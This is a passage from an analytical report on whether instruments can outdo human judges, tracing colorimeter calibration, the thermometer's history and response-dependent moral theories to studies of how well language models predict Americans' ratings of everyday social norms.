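Individual differences alone don't explain the mismatches between viewers and the meter. In the study *Color mismatch and observer metamerism*, 50 people matched six colors on an LCD and three OLED displays to a reference OLED. When the LCD's colors looked the same to them as the OLED's, the measured values of the LCD's colors were all shifted in one direction, whereas individual differences alone would have shifted them in all directions. Calibrating both kinds of display with the 1931 table would therefore give the OLED a yellow-green tint if the LCD looked neutral. It would make little sense to say that all these people were wrong about which colors matched. If "match" here means looking the same to people with normal vision, a stable consensus among such people under good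 viewing conditions is the best possible evidence of a match, and it has to override the meter's reading.

The industry has done this. HPA (2020), a trade group for film and television technology, describes a correction in which technicians add −0.006 to the meter's x reading and −0.011 to its y reading when they match an OLED to a CRT. Display Daily's *The Problem with the "Standard Observer"* reports that Matthew Donato similarly had 34 people adjust the white of high-definition displays until it matched a CRT's, then measured the result with a colorimeter to find what the instrument should read.

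Color scientists have also revised the table itself several times:

| Date | Revision | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 and 1978 | Judd's corrected table, refined by Vos | The 1931 table with a better brightness curve; the CIE never adopted it |
| 1964 | CIE observer for larger patches of color | Mainly Stiles and Burch's 1959 matches by 49 people |
| 2006 | CIE observer based on the eye's receptors | Receptor sensitivities also derived from the 1959 matches |

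The 1931 table is for patches about as wide as a thumb at arm's length, and the 1964 table is for patches about five times as wide. They differ partly because a yellow pigment in the center of the retina absorbs some short-wavelength light and is much thinner further out. Two lights can therefore match in a small patch but not in a large one, so the standard conditions in premise 1 have to include patch size. The 2006 observer is also based on matches made by people who adjusted lights until they looked the same, although it seems more purely physiological.

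These revisions have only partly helped. In the study with 50 people, the 2006 table for small patches predicted matches better than the 1931 and 1964 tables did. But Display Daily's *Display Measurement in the Post Phosphor Era* reports Sony data in which Judd's 1951 correction didn't fix the problem, and adds that the 1964 table didn't either. It also reports that displays using the same technology needed the same correction, so a fixed adjustment to the meter can work even without a perfect table.

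Baker and colleagues say the lighting industry still uses the 1931 observer out of inertia, and they recommend that anyone who needs a close match gather as many viewers as possible and show them the actual lights. The arithmetic above supports this advice, since a large group in the right conditions beats an instrument with a biased table.

### Who is right about pure green?

A better table can remove a bias that all instruments share, but it can't make people agree. In *Evaluating color consistency*, 30 people made 9,300 matches between an LCD and other displays. They disagreed considerably more about a laser projector, whose light is concentrated in a few narrow bands of wavelengths, than about ordinary LCDs, so no single table could have satisfied them all.

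The best-known disagreement is over pure green, also called unique green, which is a green with no hint of blue or yellow. Hansen (2016), in *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation*, discusses an experiment in which 50 people with normal color vision picked the wavelength that looked pure green to them:

| Wavelength (nanometers) | 490 | 500 | 503 | 507 | 513 | 517 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
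| People | 5 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 2 |

Carelessness doesn't explain the spread. Allen (2010), in *Locating the Unique Hues*, notes that one person's choices usually stay within 10 nanometers, and sometimes within 2, whereas different people's choices in one study ranged from 488 to 536 nanometers. The same light looked pure green to some people in that study and pure blue to others.

In the invented example, such lasting differences counted as biases. Counting them that way assumes a single standard, as stated in premise 1, but the data on pure green give reason to doubt that there is one. If the average choice in Allen's example, 509 nanometers, is correct, then about 90 percent of people with normal eyesight are wrong about pure green. Allen admits that favoring the people who happen to be near the average looks arbitrary.

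He also thinks the figures exaggerate the disagreement, because people are poor at telling wavelengths apart in part of the green range, so lights many nanometers apart can look similar. One study that allowed for this found that people differed from each other only 1.5 times as much as they differed from themselves. Two people who disagree about exactly which light is pure yellow will still agree that both lights are yellowish.

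If pure green is relative to each perceiver, as Jonathan Cohen's view implies, then in the invented example a person's lasting difference from the group is no longer an error, and her own error falls from 10 to 8. The instrument still predicts the group's standard response, so it will typically miss her standard by √(4² + 6²), or about 7.2. That is still slightly better than people do on average, but anyone whose own standard is more than √(8² − 4²), or about 6.9 points, from the group's judges her own colors better than the instrument does. With these numbers, that is about one person in four. An instrument calibrated to her alone would still be more accurate than she is, with an error of 4 against her 8, because bad lamps and lapses of attention would still affect her judgments. So an instrument can still outdo people if each person sets her own standard, but the argument no longer supports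 trusting one instrument for everybody.

A manufacturer usually has to pick one setting for everybody, and the average is a sensible choice because it minimizes the average squared mismatch across viewers. That doesn't show that people far from the average see colors wrongly. Sometimes a different reference group is more appropriate. Baker and colleagues suggest that a young designer lighting a home for the elderly should build a mock-up for the residents, since their eyes have yellowed with age and they will live with the lights.

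People may also share a standard for one task and not for another. In *The Use of Metamers to Compare the Color Vision of Observers*, Ezquerro, Carreño and colleagues (2001) used measured color-matching data from two people. For each of five colors, they calculated about a thousand lights that would match for one of the two. For most of the colors, the other person would have seen a mismatch. Yet the two were very similar in how large a color difference had to be before they noticed it. The study compared only two people, but it suggests that it may be clearer whose responses should count when judging how different colors are than when judging whether they match.

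Hansen points out that the disagreement extends to comparisons. A person who sees pure green at 500 nanometers will call a 500-nanometer light greener than a 510-nanometer one, and a person who sees it at 510 will say the opposite. It is hard to see why either must be mistaken. But if two people disagree about whether water at 40°C is hotter than water at 35°C, one of them is wrong, however the water feels to them.

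### How the thermometer came to overrule the hand

People once had no way to settle disagreements about heat. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells the history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). According to Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, people thought of the first crude thermometers, from the early 1600s, as devices for measuring how warm things feel. Some makers built human responses into the scale. Around 1727, John Fowler set one of his thermometer's two fixed points at the hottest water a person could bear to keep a hand in, according to a list in NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*.

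Chang holds that the makers of such instruments had to respect sensation without treating it as infallible. A new standard has to agree with the old one well enough for people to believe that both concern the same thing, but it can then correct the old one in particular cases. His example is a person who puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water. The lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer shows that its temperature is the same throughout.

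That case alone doesn't show that heat differs from color. Hands that have just been in hot or cold water are not in standard conditions, any more than eyes under a green lamp are, and a colorimeter can also correct people in bad light. A better test is a block of metal and a block of wood left outdoors on a winter night. In the morning the metal feels colder to practically everyone, even with normal hands and plenty of time to check, yet a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Here the instrument corrects a stable consensus, which is the reverse of what happened with the monitors. Similarly, in 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used a thermometer to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels the other way round. *38°C* (Gänger, 2025) recounts that in Rio de Janeiro in 1870, the physician João Vicente Torres Homem told his readers that a hand on the skin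 was no longer enough to judge a patient's fever.

The thermometer gained this authority largely because scientists found ways of checking thermometers that didn't involve anyone's sensations. They needed these checks because thermometers disagreed in ways that nobody could settle by touch. If makers set mercury, alcohol and water thermometers to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, then when the mercury one reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads 44°C and the water one 26°C. Precision can't explain the thermometer's authority, because a colorimeter is also steadier than people, yet their responses still set its standard.

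The nineteenth-century French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked which kind of thermometer agreed best with others of its kind. Granados Mateo reports in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that at high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass differed by more than 5°C. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of each other, even when filled with air of different densities. This didn't prove that the air thermometers were right, since a group of instruments can share a bias just as a group of people can. But physicists later developed a theory of how gases behave, which gave an independent reason to trust gas thermometers.

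Thermometers could be wrong too, but correcting them took better measurements, not people's reports of how cold they felt. In the 1730s or early 1740s, Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F in Siberia and wrote that his thermometer was free from the "deception" of the senses. According to the NYU notes, the mercury had frozen, which made the reading far too low. Later measurements with other instruments corrected the error by putting mercury's freezing point at about −40°C.

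Norsen objects to Chang calling this correction. He argues that people aren't mistaken when the metal feels colder to them, because how cold a thing feels depends on its temperature, its texture, how well it conducts heat and the state of the hand. The thermometer isolated one of these causes, and people formed the concept of temperature to talk about it. Norsen's account also fits the definition of response-dependence better. The link between a response-dependent property and people's responses is supposed to hold necessarily, so the property could hardly lose it over a couple of centuries. Feeling cold to the touch is still response-dependent, but people began to use "hot" and "cold" for temperature in many cases where they had previously meant how things feel.

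On either account, we can test whether we still treat a property as response-dependent by looking at what we do when an instrument disagrees with a stable consensus of normal people in good conditions. If we conclude that the instrument needs adjusting, the responses still set the standard. If we side with the instrument on independent grounds, we are talking about something that doesn't depend on those responses.

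By this test, a spectrophotometer measures one property of each kind. Other instruments can check its reading of how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength, and no number of viewers could overrule it. But the table that converts this reading into X, Y and Z can only be checked against people. Temperature became independent of people's sensations because it helped to explain much else, such as why water freezes and which way heat flows. X, Y and Z explain little apart from human vision, because they treat metamers as the same. We could still define "white" as a fixed mixture of wavelengths, whatever it looks like. But Sony's customers wanted the two screens to look alike, and hearing that the greenish monitor was correct according to the meter would probably not have satisfied them.

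## On which moral theories would the same argument apply?

The argument for trusting a colorimeter assumes that a standard response determines what color a thing is. It applies to morality only if some response likewise determines what is wrong. The early eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson came close to this view. He thought that people perceive virtue and vice through a moral sense, much as they perceive colors through their eyes. Liberty Fund's *Hutcheson and the Passions* gives one of his arguments, that we can't choose what we perceive. A bribe can get someone to say that a cruel act was kind, but it won't make the act seem kind to her.

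David Hume compares morality to color in his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He asks readers to examine a willful murder from every side. He says they will find motives, passions and thoughts, but no vice until they look inward and notice their own disapproval. He concludes that vice and virtue "may be compared to sounds, colours, heat and cold", which he calls "perceptions in the mind".

Taken literally, this puts the vice in the onlooker's mind, so an instrument would find nothing in the murder to measure. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hume elsewhere equates virtue with "the power of producing love or pride". This is a power in Locke's sense, and it belongs to the person or act that people are judging, as the argument for instruments requires. Hume's list also includes heat and cold, and people later came to trust thermometers over their hands for both, so the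 comparison alone doesn't show that morality will go on depending on responses.

Later philosophers made the comparison precise by filling in the schema from the start of the report, with its subjects, response and conditions:

| Theory | Whose response? | Which response? | Under what conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Prinz | Actual people | A lasting sentiment of disapproval | Ordinary life |
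| Roderick Firth | An ideal observer | Approval or disapproval | Full knowledge, impartiality and other ideal qualities |
| David Lewis | "We", meaning the speaker and similar people | Desiring to desire something | Having vividly imagined what it would be like |
| Michael Smith | The person acting | Desiring to do the act | Deliberating fully rationally |
| David Wiggins and John McDowell | People with a good moral sensibility | The response that the act merits | None that we can state without moral terms |

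### What people actually disapprove of

Prinz's theory is the closest to the usual account of color. According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that moral wrongness "is the property of being the object of disapprobation". This disapprobation is a sentiment, which he defines as a disposition to have certain emotions. Someone with a firm sentiment against theft may be too tired to feel anything when she reads about a burglary. Her reaction would then be wrong by her own standard, so an instrument that predicted her sentiments could be more accurate than she is.

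Human data for such an instrument are easy to get, since researchers can ask people what they disapprove of, but they would still have to decide whom to ask. Prinz, in *The Emotional Construction of Morals*, concludes that there is no single true morality, so an instrument would have to be calibrated to a particular person or society. In a society where nearly everyone was at ease with slavery, an accurate instrument would report that slavery was not wrong by that society's standard. Asking more of its members wouldn't expose a mistake, because on this theory there might be none. Prinz also argues that some moral values are better than others and that moral progress is possible. But an instrument that only tracked current sentiments wouldn't measure what makes some values better than others.

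### What people would feel or want if they were better placed

Firth avoids this result by idealizing the subject. On his theory, set out in 1952, to call an act wrong is to say how an ideal observer would react to it. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, list the observer's six qualities:

- It knows every non-moral fact.
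- It is "omnipercipient", which means that it can imagine and use all these facts at once.
- It is disinterested, so it doesn't favor anyone merely for being that particular person.
- It is dispassionate.
- It is consistent.
- It is normal in all other respects.

If the definition required the observer to know only the morally relevant facts, it would rely on a prior view of what is morally relevant. It would then have the same flaw as defining the observer as having "whatever it takes" to get the answer right.

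An instrument for Firth's theory would have to track the reactions of someone who doesn't exist. With color, as Jaffro (2015) stresses in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, the normal conditions for seeing have to be easy for many people to reach without special qualifications. Wright's and Guild's seventeen observers only had to sit down in front of the apparatus, whereas Firth's observer has to be omniscient, which nobody can be. Researchers can only approach the ideal one quality at a time. They might compare opinions of a new road between people whose houses it would destroy and people who live elsewhere, or between groups given more and fewer facts about it. Such data would show which way opinions shift as people become more impartial or better informed, but might not show where the shifts end.

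In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999), first published in 1989, a thing is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) explains the terms in this definition. To value a thing is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who desires a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. The ideal conditions are those of full imaginative acquaintance, in which a person vividly grasps what it would be like for the thing to be so. This requires less than omniscience. "We" may include everyone who shares the relevant dispositions or, in the extreme case, only the speaker.

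Some people come close to meeting these conditions for particular things. People who have cared for a dying parent probably understand what that involves better than people who have only read about it. A survey could ask both groups what they want to want, and an instrument could then try to predict what the second group would say if they knew what the first group knows.

The instrument's readings would still not show which acts are wrong, because Lewis's theory is about value. Lewis wrote that consequentialism, the view that only good and bad outcomes ultimately make acts right or wrong, is "all wrong as everyday ethics". Nolan guesses that Lewis would condemn someone who stole from his friends and family to fund an effective charity and left them destitute, even if the charity did more good than the theft did harm. Someone who followed an instrument that ranked the two outcomes perfectly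 could therefore still act wrongly. One way to avoid this problem is to count a person's own loyalty or honesty among the things that are valuable for that person to pursue. Nolan finds some support for this approach in Lewis's letters.

Smith's theory gives reason the role that Lewis's gives imagination. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), from the same symposium as Lewis's paper, Smith proposes that it is right for someone to do an act just in case he would desire to do it if he deliberated by valid principles of reason. One candidate for such a principle is limited altruism: if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, then doing so is desirable, other things being equal. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith writes of what fully rational people would desire.

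Data on what people want would help with this theory only as far as those people reason well, and we can't tell how well they reason without knowing which principles are valid. Jaffro imagines a man who hates his neighbor's garden dwarfs. Fully rational people wouldn't want him to say so, but their reason might be that the neighbor has a right to his dwarfs, that he is easily hurt, or that the two have to go on living next to each other. Jaffro argues that our beliefs about what rational people would want already depend on moral views. Anyone building an instrument would have the same problem, because there is no neutral set of "rational" answers to calibrate it on.

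Smith's theory would also require an instrument to know its user's weaknesses, because it depends on what a fully rational version of the user would want the actual user to do. A fully rational version of an alcoholic might be able to keep wine in the house, but would presumably not want the actual alcoholic to do the same. Smith accepts that there may be no valid principles of the kind he needs. In that case, all claims that acts are right would strictly be false, although he thinks we might revise our idea of rightness instead of giving it up.

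### Responses that fit

The philosopher Justin D'Arms lists Wiggins's and McDowell's views as "sensibility theories". On these theories, an act is wrong if it merits disapproval, whether or not anyone actually disapproves. Neither wrongness nor disapproval is more basic than the other. Wiggins says that being funny and our being amused are similarly "made for one another". We can't explain what is funny without mentioning amusement, or which amusement is apt without mentioning what is funny. People start with raw reactions and refine them together over generations, until it makes sense to call some proper and others improper.

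An instrument would have to track these proper reactions. Surveys can record what people think deserves disapproval, but on this view a whole panel could be mistaken, and whether it is mistaken is a moral question. We could try to recruit only the best judges. Dental researchers did this by covering the labels on a shade guide and checking who matched the tabs correctly. Acts have no such labels, so choosing the best moral judges means deciding which of their judgments are good. An instrument might still come closer to a refined sensibility than most people do, but nobody could test this without relying on their own moral views.

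Constructivists also think that moral facts depend on us, but on our norms of practical reasoning rather than our feelings or desires. Roughly, an act is wrong if anyone reasonable would agree to a rule against it. The instrument would then track the result of a procedure, so it would be more like a calculator than a color instrument. A calculator is more reliable at long division than people are, although nobody calibrated it on their average answers. But constructivists don't agree on what counts as reasonable the way mathematicians agree on the rules of division, and sentimentalists doubt that practical reason alone has enough content to settle anything.

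### If wrongness does not depend on responses

Moral realists, in the relevant sense, think an act can be wrong whatever anybody would feel about it, even under ideal conditions. If so, no standard response settles whether an act is wrong, and the argument from color doesn't apply. A language model might still be reliable for other reasons. People's moral responses may be evidence of the moral facts, as the feeling in a hand is evidence of temperature, and a model that had learned from many people might avoid some of their individual errors. Its judgments might also be based on more non-moral facts than theirs are, or be less self-serving. But it would inherit any error they all share, and finding that error would require an independent check. Physicists had a theory of gases to support their trust in gas thermometers. Moral philosophers have theories too, but they test them largely against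 people's moral judgments, which are what need checking.

If expressivism is true, the argument fails to apply for a different reason. Expressivists think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude rather than reports a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* asks whether thinking that a neighbor did something wrong is more like believing that Pluto is a planet or feeling an urge to hit a computer that won't work. Expressivists think it is more like the urge. On the simplest version of their view, there are no moral facts for an instrument to get right, though it could predict people's attitudes or point out that two of them clash. Some expressivists allow talk of moral truth, but for them, saying that a model gets morality right means endorsing its verdicts. That is another moral judgment, so it can't be neutral evidence for trusting the model.

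### Koons's objections

Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, argues against theories on which an act is wrong because it would cause a certain feeling or desire. He worries less about theories that use a judgment as the response. He also doesn't think that theories based on whether an act merits a response lead to relativism in the way that theories based on caused feelings or desires do, since slavery merited outrage even when most people felt none.

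Koons argues that there is no single moral emotion to put into the schema. After Chinese soldiers killed almost all the members of a Tibetan monastery, one surviving monk said he felt deep sadness over the stain on the soldiers' souls, rather than over his dead companions. Others might feel rage, bitterness or disgust, and Koons thinks none of these reactions would be a mistake. Anger can also be an apt response to incompetence, which isn't immoral. A list such as "anger or disgust or sadness" doesn't help, because permissible acts can cause those emotions too. He concludes that something else determines what is wrong and that our emotions only react to it.

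A sentimentalist can reply that blame can consist of different emotions in different situations. Prinz thinks, for example, that people feel disgust when someone else violates what they see as the natural order, and shame when they violate it themselves. The sentimentalist can add that this whole pattern distinguishes blame from annoyance at a clumsy waiter, even if both involve anger. This is promising, but it works only if we can describe the pattern without saying that it is the one that wrong acts produce.

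The objection matters less for building an instrument than for explaining what wrongness is. Color-matching experiments asked people whether two patches looked the same, without asking them to report an inner experience of red. Likewise, researchers can ask people whether an act is wrong without asking about their emotions. The relevant response is then a judgment, as Crispin Wright recommends for color and as Koons finds less objectionable. Lewis objects that if valuing something were only believing something about it, it would be unclear why valuing it is a way of favoring it.

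Koons's other objection starts from a worry that Lewis raised about his own theory, that if we had been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else", they would have been good. The usual remedy is to tie the standard to our *actual* dispositions, as in the case of the surgeons who swap everyone's experiences of red and green. Seasickness is then bad even in a world where everyone would value it. But Lewis thought this made the worry harder to express without removing it, and Koons adds that the remedy is useless if our actual dispositions differ from person to person.

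Koons thinks people's moral responses can differ even under ideal conditions. A committed defender of animal rights with all the facts and a perfect imagination would probably still condemn the painless killing of animals for food, while someone equally informed and imaginative might not. Their upbringing and earlier moral beliefs would still influence them, and Koons calls the contrary assumption "the myth of the innocent disposition". Requiring people to start with the *correct* moral beliefs would be circular. If they started with none, he expects their responses would be too crude to settle much.

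This is a serious disanalogy with color. People with normal eyes see the same red in a tomato whatever their theories about tomatoes, but people with opposite theories about animals may well react differently to a slaughterhouse. But Koons relies on imagined cases, and nobody has observed what people would think if they knew everything. Far more moral disagreement than he supposes may come from ignorance and self-interest. Any disagreement that remained might also be limited, as it is with color, where people who disagree about pure green still fully agree about tomatoes. Similarly, the animal-rights campaigner and the meat-eater both condemn torturing a dog for fun.

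Another option is to accept the disagreement, a problem Egan (2012) takes up in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*. A relativist can say that each person's idealized response sets the standard for that person, as Cohen does for each perceiver of color. The argument for instruments still works, but each instrument has to be calibrated to its user, and two accurate ones can give opposite verdicts on the same act. That seems harmless for judgments of pure green. But Koons objects that in morality, we assume that if one person says an act is right and another says it isn't, at most one of them is correct. Smith also thinks relativism would turn moral disapproval into mere dislike. On this view, if you don't care about justice and no reason could show that you should, my disapproving of you is as absurd as a citizen of Leningrad disapproving of a Berliner for loving Berlin.

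Finally, Koons argues that we don't need the theory. Morality probably couldn't have begun among creatures with no concern for one another, but the origin of a practice needn't determine which of its claims are true. People who care about each other can work out rules by asking what would protect everyone's well-being or freedom. Their feelings then serve as evidence. For example, if a remark humiliated someone, that counts against making it, whatever an observer would feel. If Koons is right, people's responses could still be useful for training a language model, but the average response, even under ideal conditions, would no longer be the standard of correctness.

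### An artificial advisor based on the ideal observer

Giubilini and Savulescu propose software inspired by Firth's observer, which they call an artificial moral advisor. Their paper predates today's language models, and its examples of existing technology are phone apps and IBM's Watson. A user who cares about animals but has no time to investigate farms could ask which eggs to buy, or which restaurant to visit. The advisor gathers the facts, applies the user's values and ranks the options. It resembles Firth's observer in some ways and not in others:

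| Quality | Firth's observer | The artificial moral advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Every non-moral fact | The facts that matter given the user's values |
| Using the facts together | Without limit | Far better than a person, but only for the selected facts |
| Disinterested | Always | Unless the user tells it to favor someone |
| Dispassionate | Yes | Yes, though it can advise on which emotions are appropriate |
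| Consistent | Yes | Yes, given the same values, facts and type of request |
| Otherwise normal | Yes | No, but the person using it is |

The most important difference is that Firth's observer gives one verdict for everybody, whereas the advisor's verdicts are conditional: if these are your principles, you ought to do this. A realist could accept such a statement as easily as Prinz could. The advisor can therefore outdo its user even if morality doesn't depend on anyone's responses, just as a navigation app can find a quicker route than the driver to a place the driver has chosen. This makes the advisor easier to defend than an instrument meant to detect wrongness, but it is also more limited, because it only works out what the user's own principles require.

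Many people couldn't state their principles, so Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the advisor ask them what they would consider appropriate in various situations and infer rules from the answers. This is close to calibrating an instrument on one person's responses. If the advice seems wrong to the user, she may change her principles, her opinion of the case, or how far she follows the advice. A utilitarian whose advisor tells him to give away half his income might decide that a third is enough. The user makes the final decision, much as Sony's customers did about the greenish monitor, but relies on one person's judgment instead of a consensus.

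The advisor might serve a psychopath as efficiently as a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu respond to this danger with "moral filters", basic limits that a pool of experts would choose and no user could remove. They argue that this doesn't require a view on whether relativism is true, because societies already enforce rules against killing and stealing on people who reject them. They think relativism is indefensible and hope the advisor would lead users away from it. But the filters introduce a standard that comes neither from the user nor from an ideal observer, and its content depends on who the experts are and how they choose. The limits would also stop the advisor from recommending theft to save someone from starving. Giubilini and Savulescu accept this because such cases are rare and users who know of the limit can still decide for themselves.

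## Do language models predict people's moral judgments better than individual people do?

The argument for colorimeters requires an instrument that makes smaller errors than a person does. Whether a language model meets this requirement for morality depends on how accurate the model is and how far people's judgments differ from the standard response. On questions of everyday manners, language models have come closer to the average judgment of several hundred Americans than almost any of those Americans did. On specifically moral questions, the evidence is more limited, and the models seem to have little or no advantage.

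### The same question on another day

Suppose two patients need a kidney and only one kidney is available. The first would gain ten years of life, has waited five years and has an elderly dependent. The second would gain twenty years of life and could work longer hours after the transplant, but has waited three years, has no elderly dependents and is obese. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 52 people to make this choice and others like it in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people were less likely to recognize them.

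Three of the six questions were easy. About 99 percent of all answers favored the same patient, and people almost never changed their minds. The other three were controversial, and people departed from their own usual answer on these 12 to 14 percent of the time. Only five of the 52 people answered all six consistently. People took longer on average over the answers that departed from their usual one, so haste doesn't seem to explain the wavering. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person gave to each feature, and people wavered most when the weights made the two patients nearly equal. A colorist probably has the same trouble with cloth at the edge of what he accepts.

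The choice described above split people almost evenly, with 53 percent of answers for the first patient and 47 percent for the second. More of this variation came from lasting disagreement about who should get the kidney than from individuals wavering. Participants departed from their own most common answer only 14 percent of the time, compared with about 41 percent if they had tossed a coin for each of 20 answers. By a rough calculation from the published figures, two answers from the same person differ about a fifth of the time, while two answers from different people differ about half the time.

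Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 73 percent for models of two different people. This method makes people look more inconsistent than they are. When the researchers simulated a participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models from different sessions still agreed only 89 percent of the time.

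*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people, who changed their answers to repeated choices 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. Some of them came to rely increasingly on whichever feature they cared about most. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or working out what they really thought, and their choices alone don't show which. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model trained on such answers should follow a real change of mind but ignore the effects of fatigue.

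Most changes in people's moral judgments over a week or two are probably not real changes of mind. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. Depending on the dilemma, 8 to 20 percent of people switched sides between two sessions about a week apart. When the researchers asked a third time, the people who had already switched were more likely to switch again. Only about a fifth of the switches came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas.

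The way a question is put can also affect the answer. Psychologists usually test for this by giving two versions of a question to two different groups. If 60 percent of one group approve of an act and 50 percent of the other do, presumably at least 10 percent of people would answer the two versions differently. The true figure could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparisons between groups can't show how large these effects are, and they tested four kinds of framing on the same people instead. Some experiments suggest that tiredness, alcohol or a foul smell can also change moral judgments, but other experiments contradict them, so it is unclear how much of the inconsistency in people's moral judgments these factors explain.

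If someone gives the kidney to one patient on Monday and to the other on Thursday for no reason, at least one answer is probably an error, unless they thought the patients had equal claims and chose only because the researchers required it. As with pure green, whether lasting disagreement between people is also an error depends on whether the whole group shares a single standard.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

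*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four language models predict which everyday behaviors Americans find appropriate. The study combined 37 behaviors, such as laughing, belching and talking on the phone, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In the United States, 555 people each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The average of the roughly 40 ratings for each scenario counted as the right answer.

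Each model had to estimate, to two decimal places, the average rating that people from the United States would give. The researchers asked it about every scenario five times and averaged its answers. They then calculated how far the model's estimates typically were from the panel average, in either direction, and did the same for each person's ratings.

| Model | Average error | People it beat | Average error in whole numbers | People it beat in whole numbers | Number of raters it is worth |
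|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 0.75 | 99.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 98.7% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 0.88 | 97.8% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 0.95 | 96.0% | 3.4 |

GPT-4.5 came closer to the panel average than any of the 555 people. It could give decimal answers such as 4.57, whereas people had to choose whole numbers. When Strimling and colleagues rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, GPT-4.5 was still closer than all but two people. The results were much the same when they compared each person with the models only on the scenarios that person had rated, so easier scenarios don't explain the models' lead.

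The newer GPT-5 had a larger average error than GPT-4.5, but its estimates correlated slightly better with the panel average, accounting for 91 percent of the variance rather than 89. This suggests that GPT-5 was better at telling which scenarios are more appropriate than others, but worse at placing them on the scale. That kind of error is fairly easy to reduce by calibration, as technicians did when they adjusted their meters for OLED screens.

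The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the published figures, not a result that Strimling and colleagues report. It uses the same reasoning as the example about yellow paint, and for GPT-4.5 it goes as follows:

- The panel averages have a median standard error of 0.32. With about 40 ratings each, this implies that individual ratings have a spread of 0.32 × √40, or about 2 points.
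- If a model's errors follow a bell curve, their spread is about 1.25 times the average error. For GPT-4.5, this is 1.25 × 0.68, or about 0.85.
- The average of *n* raters has an error of about 2/√*n*, which equals 0.85 when *n* is between five and six.

GPT-4.5 is therefore about as accurate as the average of six raters, and a panel of seven or eight would probably beat it. These numbers are approximate. If 555 people rated 50 scenarios each, each scenario should have had 50 ratings rather than 40, and GPT-4.5 would match about seven raters. On the other hand, its errors don't quite follow a bell curve. If they did, with a spread of 0.85, a miss of 4.7 points would almost never happen, but GPT-4.5 made one. On a measure that penalizes large misses more heavily, it would match somewhat fewer raters.

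### Reading in church and mumbling at the movies

The 4.7-point error was for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72 on average and GPT-4.5 estimated at 3.02. Here are six of GPT-4.5's ten largest errors, with the other models' errors on the same scenarios. A minus sign means that the model underestimated how appropriate people found the behavior.

| Scenario | Panel average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
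|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +3.30 | +1.97 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |

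Strimling and colleagues offer some explanations, which they admit are speculative. People who think of reading in church may have hymns and scripture in mind, while the models may picture someone ignoring the service. Films and books may make kissing at the movies seem more welcome than it is to people sitting nearby. Mumbling generally sounds rude, but it is the most considerate way to talk at the movies.

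Strimling and colleagues suspect that such errors show the limits of learning manners from text alone. The table supports this only weakly. All four models misjudged kissing and mumbling in the same direction, but only GPT-4.5 made the error about waving, and GPT-5 rated reading in church as *more* appropriate than people did. GPT-5 was also almost exactly right about reading in class, while Claude was nearly 6 points off.

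Still, the models' errors across all 555 scenarios are clearly related. The correlations between pairs of models range from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini. (A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's errors wouldn't help predict the other's, and 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly.) The method itself creates a little of this correlation. If the 40 or so people who rated a scenario happened to be unusually tolerant, all four models would seem too strict about it. But with that many raters, this effect should produce correlations of only about 0.1.

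Consulting a second model is therefore less useful than it seems, as is consulting a second colorimeter that uses the same table. If the four models' errors were equally large and independent, averaging their estimates would halve the error. With the correlations that Strimling and colleagues found, it would cut the error by only about a fifth. The peculiarities of four people who rate the scenarios separately are much more likely to cancel out.

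### Was it a fair contest?

The models estimated what other people would say, while the people gave their own ratings. A man who sees nothing wrong with cursing on a bus may know that most people mind. His high rating would then count as an error, although he might have predicted the panel average correctly if asked.

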